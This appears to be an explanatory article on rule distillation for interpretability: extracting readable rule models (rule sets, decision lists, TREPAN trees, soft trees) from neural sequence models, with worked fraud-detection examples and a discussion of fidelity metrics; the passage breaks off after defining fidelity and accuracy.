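# Distilling black-box sequence models into rules

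## What it means to explain a sequence model with rules

Rule distillation is a way to explain a machine-learning model that people cannot read directly. An investigator trains a second model, built from if-then rules, to give the same answers as the first, and then reads the rules. The first model is called the *teacher* and the second the *student*, or surrogate. Distillation in general means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In rule distillation, the student is also a different kind of model from the teacher. The explanation is *post hoc*, meaning that it is produced after the teacher has been trained and does not change the teacher.

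A sequence model takes an ordered list as input, such as the words of a text or the payments on an account. Payment companies use such models to score accounts for fraud, but when a customer complains about a ban, support staff have to search raw transactions to work out whether the customer really was a fraudster (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022, *RuDi*). Rules that experts write by hand are easier to defend, but experts miss patterns, and fraudsters change their habits. Distillation is an attempt to obtain rules while keeping the model.

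Inspecting the teacher's internals does not reveal the rules. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons. Even a network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. A concept meaningful to a person usually appears as a pattern across many hidden units (the small computing elements between input and output), and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

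### A model that reads three kinds of event

Suppose a security model reads an account's history as a string of letters: p for a password change, g for a gift-card purchase, and o for anything else. It flags the account exactly when a g comes immediately after a p, so it flags p g o and clears p o g. The model is a neural network, and an investigator who does not know this condition can only submit strings and write down the answers.

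Accounts with exactly three events are the easy case. The teacher flags six of the 27 possible strings. A student can describe those six with rules made of *literals*, which are true-or-false conditions such as "event 2 is p".

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, define a *rule set* as an unordered collection of rules that gives a positive answer if at least one rule applies and a negative answer otherwise. Two rules are enough here:

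- Rule A: if event 1 is p and event 2 is g, flag.
- Rule B: if event 2 is p and event 3 is g, flag.

A *decision list* (Vidal and Ferry call it a rule list) has an order. The first line whose condition holds settles the answer, and the rest do not matter:

1. If event 2 is o, clear.
2. Else if event 1 is p and event 2 is g, flag.
3. Else if event 2 is g, clear.
4. Else if event 3 is g, flag.
5. Else clear.

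A *decision tree* has a test at each branching point and an answer at each end. This one first checks event 2. If event 2 is o, the answer is "clear". If event 2 is g, the tree tests whether event 1 is p. If event 2 is p, the tree tests whether event 3 is g. In either case, the answer is "flag" if the second test is true and "clear" if it is false.

| Events | Teacher | Rule set | Decision list | Path through the tree |
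|---|---|---|---|---|
| p g o | flag | rule A applies | line 2 | event 2 is g, event 1 is p |
| o p g | flag | rule B applies | line 4 | event 2 is p, event 3 is g |
| g p o | clear | no rule applies | line 5 | event 2 is p, event 3 is not g |
| p o g | clear | no rule applies | line 1 | event 2 is o |
| o g g | clear | no rule applies | line 3 | event 2 is g, event 1 is not p |

All three students agree with the teacher on all 27 strings, but they have to be read differently. Rule B is true of the teacher on its own, while line 4 of the decision list is not, because the teacher clears o o g. Line 4 works only because lines 1 to 3 have already handled every string whose second event is not p, so quoting it alone in a report would make a false claim about the model.

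*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines precisely what it means for a rule to be true or false. A rule there has the form φ(*x*) ⇒ ψ(*N*(*x*)), which means that whenever the input *x* meets condition φ, the network's output *N*(*x*) meets condition ψ. The rule is false if it fails for any input. For example, "If the string contains a p and a g, the teacher flags it" is false because the teacher doesn't flag g p o. Our example has only 27 strings, so anyone can check a rule by hand. For real networks, the same paper shows that some natural questions about extracted rules are co-NP-hard when the rules can use conditions made from linear inequalities, so no known method answers them quickly in every case. Most methods in this field only produce a student that imitates the teacher on a sample of inputs, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

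Two variations on the basic forms are common. An *m-of-n* rule applies when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold, so it can replace a long list of ordinary rules. Weighted rules each have a number, and the system acts when the numbers for the rules that apply add up to more than a threshold. Zhang and colleagues build student models with weighted rules because fraud teams already work that way. Any of these forms can be hard to read. Zhang and colleagues complain that some earlier rule learners produced clauses with dozens of literals, and a tree with a thousand leaves would be no easier to follow.

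### Why order and length cause trouble

The students above depend on every account having three events. An account with four events needs a third rule, for a p in position 3 and a g in position 4, and an account with fifty needs 49 rules that all express the same idea. The investigator could keep only the last fifty events, but the rules would then miss any earlier p g pair, even though it still affects the teacher's output.

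Most rule learners expect a table with one row per case and the same columns in every row. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) surveys 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from trained models. It notes that numerical learning commonly works on arrays whose size the designer fixes in advance. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier learned rule models because they needed fixed-length feature vectors and could not take behaviour sequences.

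Counting each symbol fits histories of any length into a fixed table, but it discards the symbols' order before the rule learner starts. If each account has three columns, for the number of p's, g's and o's, then p g o and g p o become the same row. The teacher flags one of these strings and clears the other, so no rule over the three counts can match it on both.

A better column would be "some g comes immediately after a p". With that literal, the student needs only one rule, which is exact for sequences of any length. But a person or a search program has to find that literal first. *A Brief Survey on Sequence Classification* (Xing, Pei and Keogh) notes that sequences have no explicit features and that the number of potential features can be very high. Three event types allow nine adjacent pairs, but two hundred allow 40,000 pairs and eight million triples, even without considering gaps,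 counts or amounts of money. Much of the work in distilling a sequence model goes into choosing the literals, and a poor choice limits every student that uses them.

### Two kinds of teacher

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, using only the previous state and the new item. It computes its answer from the final state. For the security model, the state must distinguish three situations: a p g pair has already occurred, no pair has occurred but the last event was p, or neither is the case. A trained network may spread these situations over hundreds of unlabeled numbers. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, adds learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops, which helps it carry information over long stretches.

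A *transformer* processes all the positions in a sequence together. Each item starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the item and its place in the sequence. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of the vectors from other positions, and further computation transforms the result. In the security model, attention could bring the vector for the preceding event to each g, so that the next step can detect whether that event was a p. A later layer could then combine the results over the whole string. The intermediate numbers in either kind of network are its *activations*, which an investigator can record only with full access to the network, not from its answers alone.

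### Answers only, or the units inside

That difference in access underlies the oldest division of the field. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. *Decompositional* methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. *Eclectic* methods mix the two approaches. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) defines them as methods that examine the units but produce rules that connect inputs directly to outputs.

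Craven uses a single unit to show how rules can be extracted from a network's weights. The unit has five on-or-off inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it turns on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two inputs are, so "1 and 2 and not 5" is a valid rule. Without the condition on input 5, the sum could be as low as 6 and the rule would fail. Two more rules, "1 and 2 and 3" and "1 and 3 and not 5", complete the description. In a network with several layers, a decompositional method extracts rules for every unit in this way, assuming each hidden unit is roughly on or roughly off, and then substitutes the rules into one another.

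Decompositional methods need a lot of computation to search for rules. With *n* yes-or-no inputs, a rule may require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which makes 3ⁿ candidates: 243 for Craven's unit and about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs. The sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's activation, which cuts the number to 2ⁿ, still about a million for twenty inputs. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks for this reason. Pedagogical methods avoid searching through the units and work on any model that returns answers, but they learn about the teacher only from the inputs that someone chose to try.

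The history of rule extraction starts with expert systems, which reproduce a specialist's judgement, usually from hand-written rules. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) replaced the hand-written rules with a small trained network, which in his example diagnosed faults in an imaginary lemonade factory. His system, MACIE, justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although its knowledge base contained none. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first proper extraction method to 1988 and describe many more through the 1990s, followed by a decline and then a revival when interpretability became a concern again.

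Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, gave the field its taxonomy. They argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation, and they sorted the existing techniques along five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, how much computation the algorithm needs, how well it carries over to other networks, and its "translucency", meaning how much it uses the network's internal structure. The pedagogical and decompositional labels come from this last dimension. The pedagogical idea is slightly older. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits it to Craven and Jude Shavlik, who in 1994 proposed treating extraction as an ordinary learning task whose target is "the function computed by the network". The labels are still in use. *Bern2Edge* (2026) classifies TREPAN,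 Craven's tree-growing algorithm, as pedagogical and DeepRED, which works through a deep network layer by layer, as decompositional.

These labels do not always show how much access to the network a method needs. Validity interval analysis, a method from 1995, tests a proposed rule by working out what range of activations each unit could take if the rule's conditions held. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, lists it as pedagogical because its rules run from inputs to outputs, but running it requires the network's weights. Craven's terms can also confuse readers, since he calls input-to-output methods "global" and unit-by-unit methods "local". In current usage, a global explanation covers the model's whole behaviour and a local one covers a single decision.

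The 1995 taxonomy grew out of work on feedforward networks, which take a fixed input and keep no state, and it did not fit sequence models well. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) added a "compositional" category, mainly for methods that turn a recurrent network into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence item by item. These methods do not extract rules from single units, as Zhou explains, but they are not pedagogical either. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later review, describes such work as active since the early 1990s. Zhang and colleagues state that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first study to distil sequence models into rule systems. That claim is plausible for weighted rules over customer behaviour, but too broad if automata count as rules.

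### Two goals that look alike

People extract rules from networks for two purposes, which Zhou argues the field had confused. One is to understand how a given trained network works, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. The other is to obtain a model that is both accurate and readable, using the network as a tool, which he calls rule extraction *using* neural networks.

A student meant to replace the teacher and a student meant to explain it should give different answers wherever the teacher is wrong. Suppose thieves often change the password, do something unrelated, and then buy the gift card. The string p o g is then a theft, but the security model misses it. A replacement should flag p o g, while a student that explains the model should clear it, because the model does. *Fidelity* is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the student's answer matches the teacher's.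 It is the natural measure for a student that explains, whereas a replacement should be judged against the true labels. Zhou even argues that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable when the aim is to understand it, since they cannot show how it works.

Zhou ranked an accurate, readable model as the main goal and understanding the network as the secondary one. The order is closer to the reverse in Zhang and colleagues' fraud setting, where the teacher keeps making the predictions and experts examine the rules to audit it. Zhang and colleagues also hope the rules will add new patterns to existing rule systems, which is closer to Zhou's main goal. From here on, the goal is to understand a given teacher, so a student that corrects one of the teacher's mistakes is wrong on that case.

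## Training a rule model on the teacher's answers

To build a student that explains the teacher, the investigator trains it on the teacher's answers and leaves the true labels out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its answer.
3. Fit a rule model to the recorded answers.
4. Run the teacher and the student on fresh inputs and compare their answers.

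Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, use something close to the simplest version. Some of their teachers predict people's gender from the Facebook pages they have liked or the films they have watched, and another classifies tweets about airlines as positive or not. They run the teacher on every record and replace the true labels with its predictions. They then apply CART, a standard algorithm that grows a decision tree by repeatedly picking the test that best separates the labels. They limit the tree to a depth of five, which allows at most 32 rules with five conditions each, and check it on held-out records.

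Vidal and Ferry formulate step 3 as finding the student *g* of the chosen form that minimizes L(*g*, *h*) + λR(*g*), where *h* is the teacher. L grows with the disagreement between the two models, and R grows with the size of the student. λ sets how much agreement the investigator will give up for shorter rules. The formula does not use the true labels, so existing rule learners work without modification, including those that search for a provably optimal tree.

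Training on the true labels instead of the teacher's answers can change the rules. In the earlier example, the security model misses thefts that follow the pattern p o g. A learner trained on the true labels would tend towards the rule "some g comes after a p", which is useful for detecting fraud but doesn't describe the model correctly. The teacher's answers lead it to "some g comes immediately after a p". True labels are also noisy, since two accounts with the same history can have different labels if one victim never complained, whereas a deterministic teacher always gives the same answer to the same string. The teacher can also label inputs that nobody has labeled, including invented ones, and TREPAN makes heavy use of this.

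### TREPAN step by step

Ordinary tree learners have less data to work with at each level of the tree. A thousand records at the top become about 31 per node after five even splits, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN, which Craven developed with Shavlik, generates new inputs to make up the difference. It starts with the network's training examples, relabeled with the network's answers. It requires a minimum number of inputs at each node before it chooses a test or an answer there. Craven set this minimum at 10,000 in his main experiments, so if 300 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates another 9,700 inputs and queries the network on them.

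**Drawing the inputs.** An invented input is useful only if it satisfies every condition on the path to the node. TREPAN builds it one feature at a time, drawing each value from that feature's distribution in the training data, restricted to values that meet the path's conditions. An *m*-of-*n* test complicates this because an input can satisfy it in several ways. In Craven's example, *x*₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and *x*₂ is true half the time. The path requires *x*₁ > 0.4 and at least one of "*x*₁ < 0.6" and "*x*₂ is true". Given the first requirement, the two options have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one option to impose, with proportional chances of 2/5 and 3/5, and draws the remaining values without regard to the other option. This is quick but produces too many inputs that meet both options, 40% of the draws instead of the correct 25%.

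To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition with the highest information gain, the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. It then tries adding conditions, for example changing "2 of {*a*, *b*}" to "2 of {*a*, *b*, *c*}" or "3 of {*a*, *b*, *c*}". It keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects any addition that doesn't significantly change how the test splits the inputs. Finally, it drops any condition it can remove without reducing information gain.

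**Choosing the next node.** Most tree learners finish one branch before they start another. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% but matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The aim is that a user who stops early still gets the most useful part of the tree. In Craven's tests, growing the tree a whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity, so the practical benefit was finer control over size.

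TREPAN stops splitting a node and makes it a leaf when the network has given the same answer to enough of the inputs that reach it. The number needed is *z*²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and *z* depends on the confidence required. At Craven's 99% confidence level, *z* is about 2.33, so a tolerance of 5% requires about 103 identical answers. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 31 tests in these experiments. TREPAN then chooses the tree with the highest fidelity on held-out data from the sequence it has built, and merges branches that lead only to identical answers.

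Craven tried TREPAN on six classification tasks in the mid-1990s. He compared it with C4.5, a popular tree learner, which he trained on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
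| Promoters (gene start signals) in bacterial DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Faults in telephone lines | 65.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Party of members of Congress, from their votes | 92.2 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, even though TREPAN never used a true label. A different tree learner, which also had *m*-of-*n* tests, was more accurate than TREPAN on word stress, at 85.3%. Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks outperform trees, so the table is little evidence of how TREPAN would do on tasks where they don't. The teachers were also small. Most had no more than one hidden layer, and the largest was a group of twenty networks for the telephone task. Every example had a fixed number of features, even in the DNA tasks, so these tasks didn't test TREPAN on sequences of varying length.

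TREPAN picks one test at a time and never revises it, so it may miss a better tree. This is hard to avoid using only the teacher's answers, because learning decision trees from queries is computationally hard, according to *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024). The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that also uses the network's internals, but the algorithm assumes that the network encodes every path of the tree in a simple linear form.

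### Copying labels, probabilities or rankings

TREPAN copies *hard labels*, the teacher's final decisions. Two of Craven's other experiments show the drawback of this. In one, a network predicted the next day's change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and Craven had TREPAN reproduce only the direction, up or down. Fidelity reached nearly 80% with the tree's first test and barely improved as the tree grew. Craven attributes this to most predictions being close to zero, which made the direction flip many times across the space of inputs. The tree missed many of these flips but captured the large movements, and trading on its predictions produced a profit curve close to the network's.

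The other network controlled elevators in a simulated building. It estimated the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, and chose the action with the higher value. The tree matched its choice about 90% of the time, and the disagreements clustered where the two values were almost equal. Hard labels give a near-tie the same weight as a clear decision, so Craven suggested a third label, "either", for near-ties.

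*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) trains a student directly on the teacher's probabilities, which preserve the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. The student is a *soft decision tree*. At each node, an input **x** goes right with probability σ(**x**·**w** + *b*), where **w** and *b* are learned and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and these probabilities are the same for every input. Training adjusts all the nodes and leaves together to bring the leaves' probabilities close to the target probabilities, giving the most weight to the leaves an input is most likely to reach. To explain one answer, a reader follows the most probable path from the top.

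On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. Distillation from a network that scored 99.21% raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%, closing about half the gap. On positions from the game Connect Four, distillation raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On measurements of printed letters, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing only about a sixth of the gap to the teacher, a group of networks that scored 95.9%.

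These results are better evidence about replacing a network than about explaining one, because Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, and their MNIST targets mixed the network's probabilities with the true labels. Soft trees can also be hard to read because each node tests a weighted sum of the whole input. For images, a person can view the weights as a picture, but for two hundred event counts, the weights are only a list of numbers. Probability targets don't require soft trees. *XPROAX* (2021), for example, explains text classifiers using the teacher's probabilities instead of only its final decision.

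The third option is to train the student to rank cases in the same order as the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives four accounts fraud scores of 0.97, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.02, and flags those above 0.5. A student that scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ranks them in the same order but flags none of them at that cutoff. This is no problem for a fraud team that works down the list from the top and sets its own cutoff, and Zhang and colleagues use a ranking target for their fraud rules. But the ranking would not explain well why the teacher flagged the second account and not the third, because it doesn't show where the teacher's cutoff lies.

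### Which inputs to try

Real records are the natural starting point. They don't need true labels, so an investigator can use data that was useless for training the teacher, such as the many DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterized. There may be too few real records, though. When Craven stopped TREPAN from generating inputs, fidelity fell on the heart, word-stress and promoter tasks but hardly changed on the protein-coding task, which had 20,000 real examples.

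Sampling uniformly from all possible inputs has the opposite problem. A small tree can't describe everything, and Craven found that uniform sampling considerably reduced fidelity to the network on real test cases in three of the six tasks. It makes sense for someone who wants the rules to hold equally well everywhere, including on inputs that only an attacker would send.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, sample new inputs for each tree node from a model of the real data. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes it as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within a cluster, but having several clusters preserves some of the relationships between features. For example, one cluster might hold older patients with many prescriptions and another younger patients with few. To split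 a node, the algorithm draws inputs that satisfy the node's conditions, queries the teacher on them, and picks the best split. Every condition is a threshold on one feature, so the algorithm can sample directly from the region that satisfies them all.

An alternative is rejection sampling, which draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches it, collecting a thousand usable inputs takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees with their own algorithm and ten with an older one that uses rejection sampling, all from the same diabetes-risk model. With 20,000 samples, corresponding nodes in pairs of trees from their algorithm had the same test 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the older one. They also prove that, as the number of samples increases, their tree converges to the one that the same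 step-by-step method would build with unlimited data. More samples therefore reduce the effect of chance on the tree, but a tree of that size may still match the teacher poorly.

Training on more of the teacher's answers can greatly improve a tree's performance even when it raises fidelity only slightly. A workshop paper by the same team, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), compares the method with CART on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. CART used only the teacher's answers on the training data. Its tree matched the controller on 83.8% of test states, and the actively sampled tree matched it on 86.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, CART's tree earned a reward of 35.6 and the actively sampled tree earned 190.0, close to the controller's 200.0. Presumably CART's tree was wrong in the few states that decide whether the pole falls.

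### Why invented sequences go wrong

TREPAN draws each feature separately, which is risky when features depend on one another, as they nearly always do in a sequence. Suppose a company's accounts have only two histories, p g o and o o g, in equal numbers, and a network learns to flag the first and clear the second. Position 1 is then p or o, position 2 is g or o, and position 3 is o or g, each half the time. Sampling the positions separately produces eight strings with equal probability, and six of them, such as p o g and o g g, match no real account. Longer sequences make this worse because each added position can introduce another mismatch.

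The network still returns an answer for those six strings, but its training didn't determine what that answer should be. It could have learned to flag strings that start with p, strings with g in the middle, or some combination of the two. A student that fits all eight strings may need several tests to describe this accidental behavior, although one test is enough for the real accounts. The extra tests can describe the network accurately without helping the reader understand how it treats real accounts.

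Craven's telephone task seems to be a case of this. TREPAN did considerably better on it without its invented inputs. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies among the features, which his feature-by-feature sampling ignored.

Yet restricting the queries to real data has a cost too. On the two real histories, "event 1 is p" and "event 2 is g" both match the network perfectly, and no number of real accounts will show which condition the network uses. The string p o g would separate them. An investigator therefore wants inputs that break the usual patterns a little while staying close to what the teacher was built for. (Methods that extract automata search for such counterexamples systematically.)

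### Generating text to query a language model

The conflict is easy to see in text. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains a single decision by deleting random words, querying the teacher on each damaged version, and fitting a linear model that gives every word a weight. The version of LIME that *LAMP* (2025) uses for comparison makes 50 damaged copies of each text and deletes each word with a probability between 10% and 30%. The results often don't read like natural text. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". They argue that a classifier trained on natural text gives unreliable answers to such fragments, and that these answers distort the student.

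The method fixes which words must stay and has a language model replace the others with fluent alternatives. Half the replacements are meant to preserve the teacher's label and half to change it. Each set of fixed words produces one new text, and 20 texts are enough for one explanation. The student is still a linear model of one decision, but a rule learner could use the same queries.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability, with 50 texts for each. They scored how well the word weights picked out the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, on a scale where random weights get about 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. Their method scored 0.681 on sentiment, against 0.439 for a rival that lets a language model paraphrase freely. On acceptability the scores were 0.598 and 0.391. They attribute the difference to free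 paraphrases changing vocabulary, tone and syntax together, so that the student can't isolate which change affected the answer. That is plausible, but the test measures agreement with people rather than with the teacher, so a correct explanation would lose points if the classifier relied on a word that no person would choose.

Other recent work generates queries to imitate a model over a whole task. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) trains a small neural network to reproduce a language model's judgements of patients. It proposes querying the language model on real patients, on synthetic ones from a generative model fitted beforehand, or on both. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) describes training a small language model on synthetic search queries. The researchers varied the queries by using loose prompts, prompts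 with strict limits on length and topic, and prompts that included examples from real search logs. Three large models then labeled the queries. A majority vote settled 80% of the labels, and the model that had done best in a manual check decided the rest. Combining labels this way is sensible for building a good router, but it would make an explanation unreliable, because the combined labels do not reflect the behavior of any one model.

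Copying a model doesn't always require realistic inputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews attacks that copy models through their public interfaces, including some that successfully copied text classifiers using random or unnatural queries. But an attacker can use a student as large as the teacher, with enough capacity to learn the teacher's behavior on both nonsense and real text. A tree with 32 leaves doesn't have that capacity, so using any of them to describe nonsense leaves fewer for the inputs people care about.

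## Measuring fidelity, accuracy and rule size

As Zhou notes, fidelity usually means how often the student and the teacher give the same label. This label agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a student that has learned nothing.

Suppose the teacher is a fraud model that flags 20 of 1,000 test accounts. A student that never flags anyone agrees with it on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%. A second student flags 20 accounts, only 10 of which the teacher also flagged. It disagrees with the teacher on 20 accounts, so its fidelity is also 98%. Two other common measures distinguish these students.

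| Measure | Student that never flags | Student that flags 20, half of them as the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

*Macro-F1* starts with a separate score for each label:

F1 = 2 × (inputs that both models give the label) / (inputs the teacher gives it + inputs the student gives it).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) uses it to measure fidelity, with the network's predictions in place of the correct answers. The average doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. A student that flags only 10 of the 20 accounts the teacher flags has an F1 of 0.67 on the "flag" label, and so does a student that flags all 20 plus 20 others. The first student's rules would make the teacher look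 more lenient than it is, and the second's would make it look stricter. Macro-F1 is also sensitive to single predictions when a label has few examples. If the student in the right-hand column swapped one of its wrong flags for a right one, its score would rise by about 0.025.

*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

Kappa adjusts the agreement between two models for chance, which is how often they would agree if each kept its overall rate of flagging but picked accounts at random. For two models that each flag 2% of accounts, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08%, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. If both models flagged half the accounts, the same agreement would give 0.96. Kappa is therefore useful for comparing two students on one task, but not for comparing tasks on which the teacher flags very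 different shares of cases.

All three measures come from four counts: the accounts flagged by both models, by only the teacher, by only the student, and by neither. Publishing the counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. If the counts aren't published, it helps to report how often the teacher gives its most common answer, as Gao, Huang and colleagues do in *J-Miner* (2026). On their six two-class text tasks, always giving that answer matches the teacher in only 50.0% to 57.2% of cases, so a fidelity of 90% means much more there than it would for the fraud model.

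### Agreement on order and on scores

Zhang and colleagues train their student to rank accounts as the teacher does, and they also measure its fidelity by ranking. They take every pair of accounts *i* and *j*, in both orders, and check whether each model scores *i* above *j*. Fidelity is the share of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs on which the two models agree. If the student ties two accounts that the teacher separates, the models agree on one order and disagree on the other, so a tie counts as half an agreement. A student that gives every account the same score therefore gets 0.5, which is the baseline for Zhang and colleagues' results of 0.76 to 0.92 with a recurrent teacher.

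Pairwise agreement gives every pair equal weight, so it can be misleading when only a few accounts matter. When the fraud model flags 20 of 1,000 accounts, neither account is flagged in 479,710 of the 499,500 pairs. A student could copy the teacher's ranking but move the 20 flagged accounts from the top of the list to the bottom. A fraud team working down the student's list would reach the suspicious accounts last, yet the student's ranking fidelity would be 96%, because it misorders only the 19,600 pairs of one flagged and one unflagged account.

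When the size of the score matters as well as the order, the usual measure is *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)².

Here *y*ᵢ is the teacher's score for input *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the student's, and *ȳ* is the teacher's average score. A perfect copy gets 1, a student that always predicts that average gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, use *R*² to decide which student model is worth interpreting. They trained six transformers to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits. The traits were Expression, which covers development and style, and Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics. Each prompt had about 12,700 essays. They then computed 61 features from the text of each essay, such as sentence length and word overlap between neighboring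 sentences, and fitted four kinds of student model to predict the transformers' scores from these features.

| Student | *R*² across the six teachers | Essays used for the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on six groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | the ones it was fitted to |
| Linear model on clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | the ones it was fitted to |
| Linear model on factors found by statistical analysis | 0.43–0.86 | the ones it was fitted to |
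| Random forest on the separate features | 0.81–0.95 | held-out essays |

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, performed best for every teacher, even though it was tested on unseen essays, which is harder. A model based on the six theoretical groups would have been the easiest to read, but it missed around half of the variation in the teacher's scores. The forest has 100 trees up to ten levels deep, which is too much to read directly, so Hemenway and Wolfe summarized it with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features.

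At an *R*² of 0.95, the typical gap between student and teacher (the root-mean-square error) is √0.05, or 22%, of the standard deviation of the teacher's scores. At 0.81 it is 44%. *R*² also depends on how much the teacher's scores vary across the test set, so errors of the same size give a lower *R*² on a class of similar essays than on a mixed one. It doesn't show whether the missing 5% to 19% of the variance is spread across many essays or comes from one unusual kind.

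High fidelity also didn't explain their most interesting finding. The top feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength", which combines the word overlap between sentences with the number of sentences. For Expression, features that matched headings in the scoring rubric made up 90% to 95% of the importance of the leading features. For Conventions they made up only 12% to 18%. Perhaps the transformers reward long, connected essays when they are supposed to be judging grammar. The low figure for Conventions may also be due to the method, because the grammar features were crude, including checks for things like a space before a punctuation mark, and a single researcher had matched features to the rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. All the measures here are of what Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable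 Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call *external* fidelity, which is agreement between outputs. *Internal* fidelity is about whether the student reaches its outputs in the same way as the teacher.

### How many test cases, and which ones

Fidelity measured on a small test set is a rough estimate. If a student matches the teacher on 95% of 400 randomly drawn cases, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 97%. Narrowing that interval to half a point on either side takes about 7,300 cases. Even a perfect match on 400 cases is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 0.75%, or 7,500 accounts in a million.

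This calculation accounts only for random sampling error, not for whether the investigator sampled the right population. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, raises this problem for agents, which are models whose actions affect which situations they meet next. Fidelity can differ depending on whether the investigator measures it on the situations the teacher meets, those the student meets when it is in control, or a selection that matters for a particular question. Bewley's examples include decision trees that imitate a driving policy. The largest trees matched the policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

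A fraud model has a milder version of the same problem. Fidelity measured on last year's accounts may not hold for this year's, and fidelity over all accounts may be much higher than fidelity over those near the cutoff, whose owners are most likely to complain and ask for a reason.

### When the teacher is wrong

Write *h*(*x*) for the teacher's answer to input *x*, *g*(*x*) for the student's and *y*(*x*) for the correct one. Zhou's two definitions are then

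fidelity = 1 − Prob[*g*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[*g*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)].

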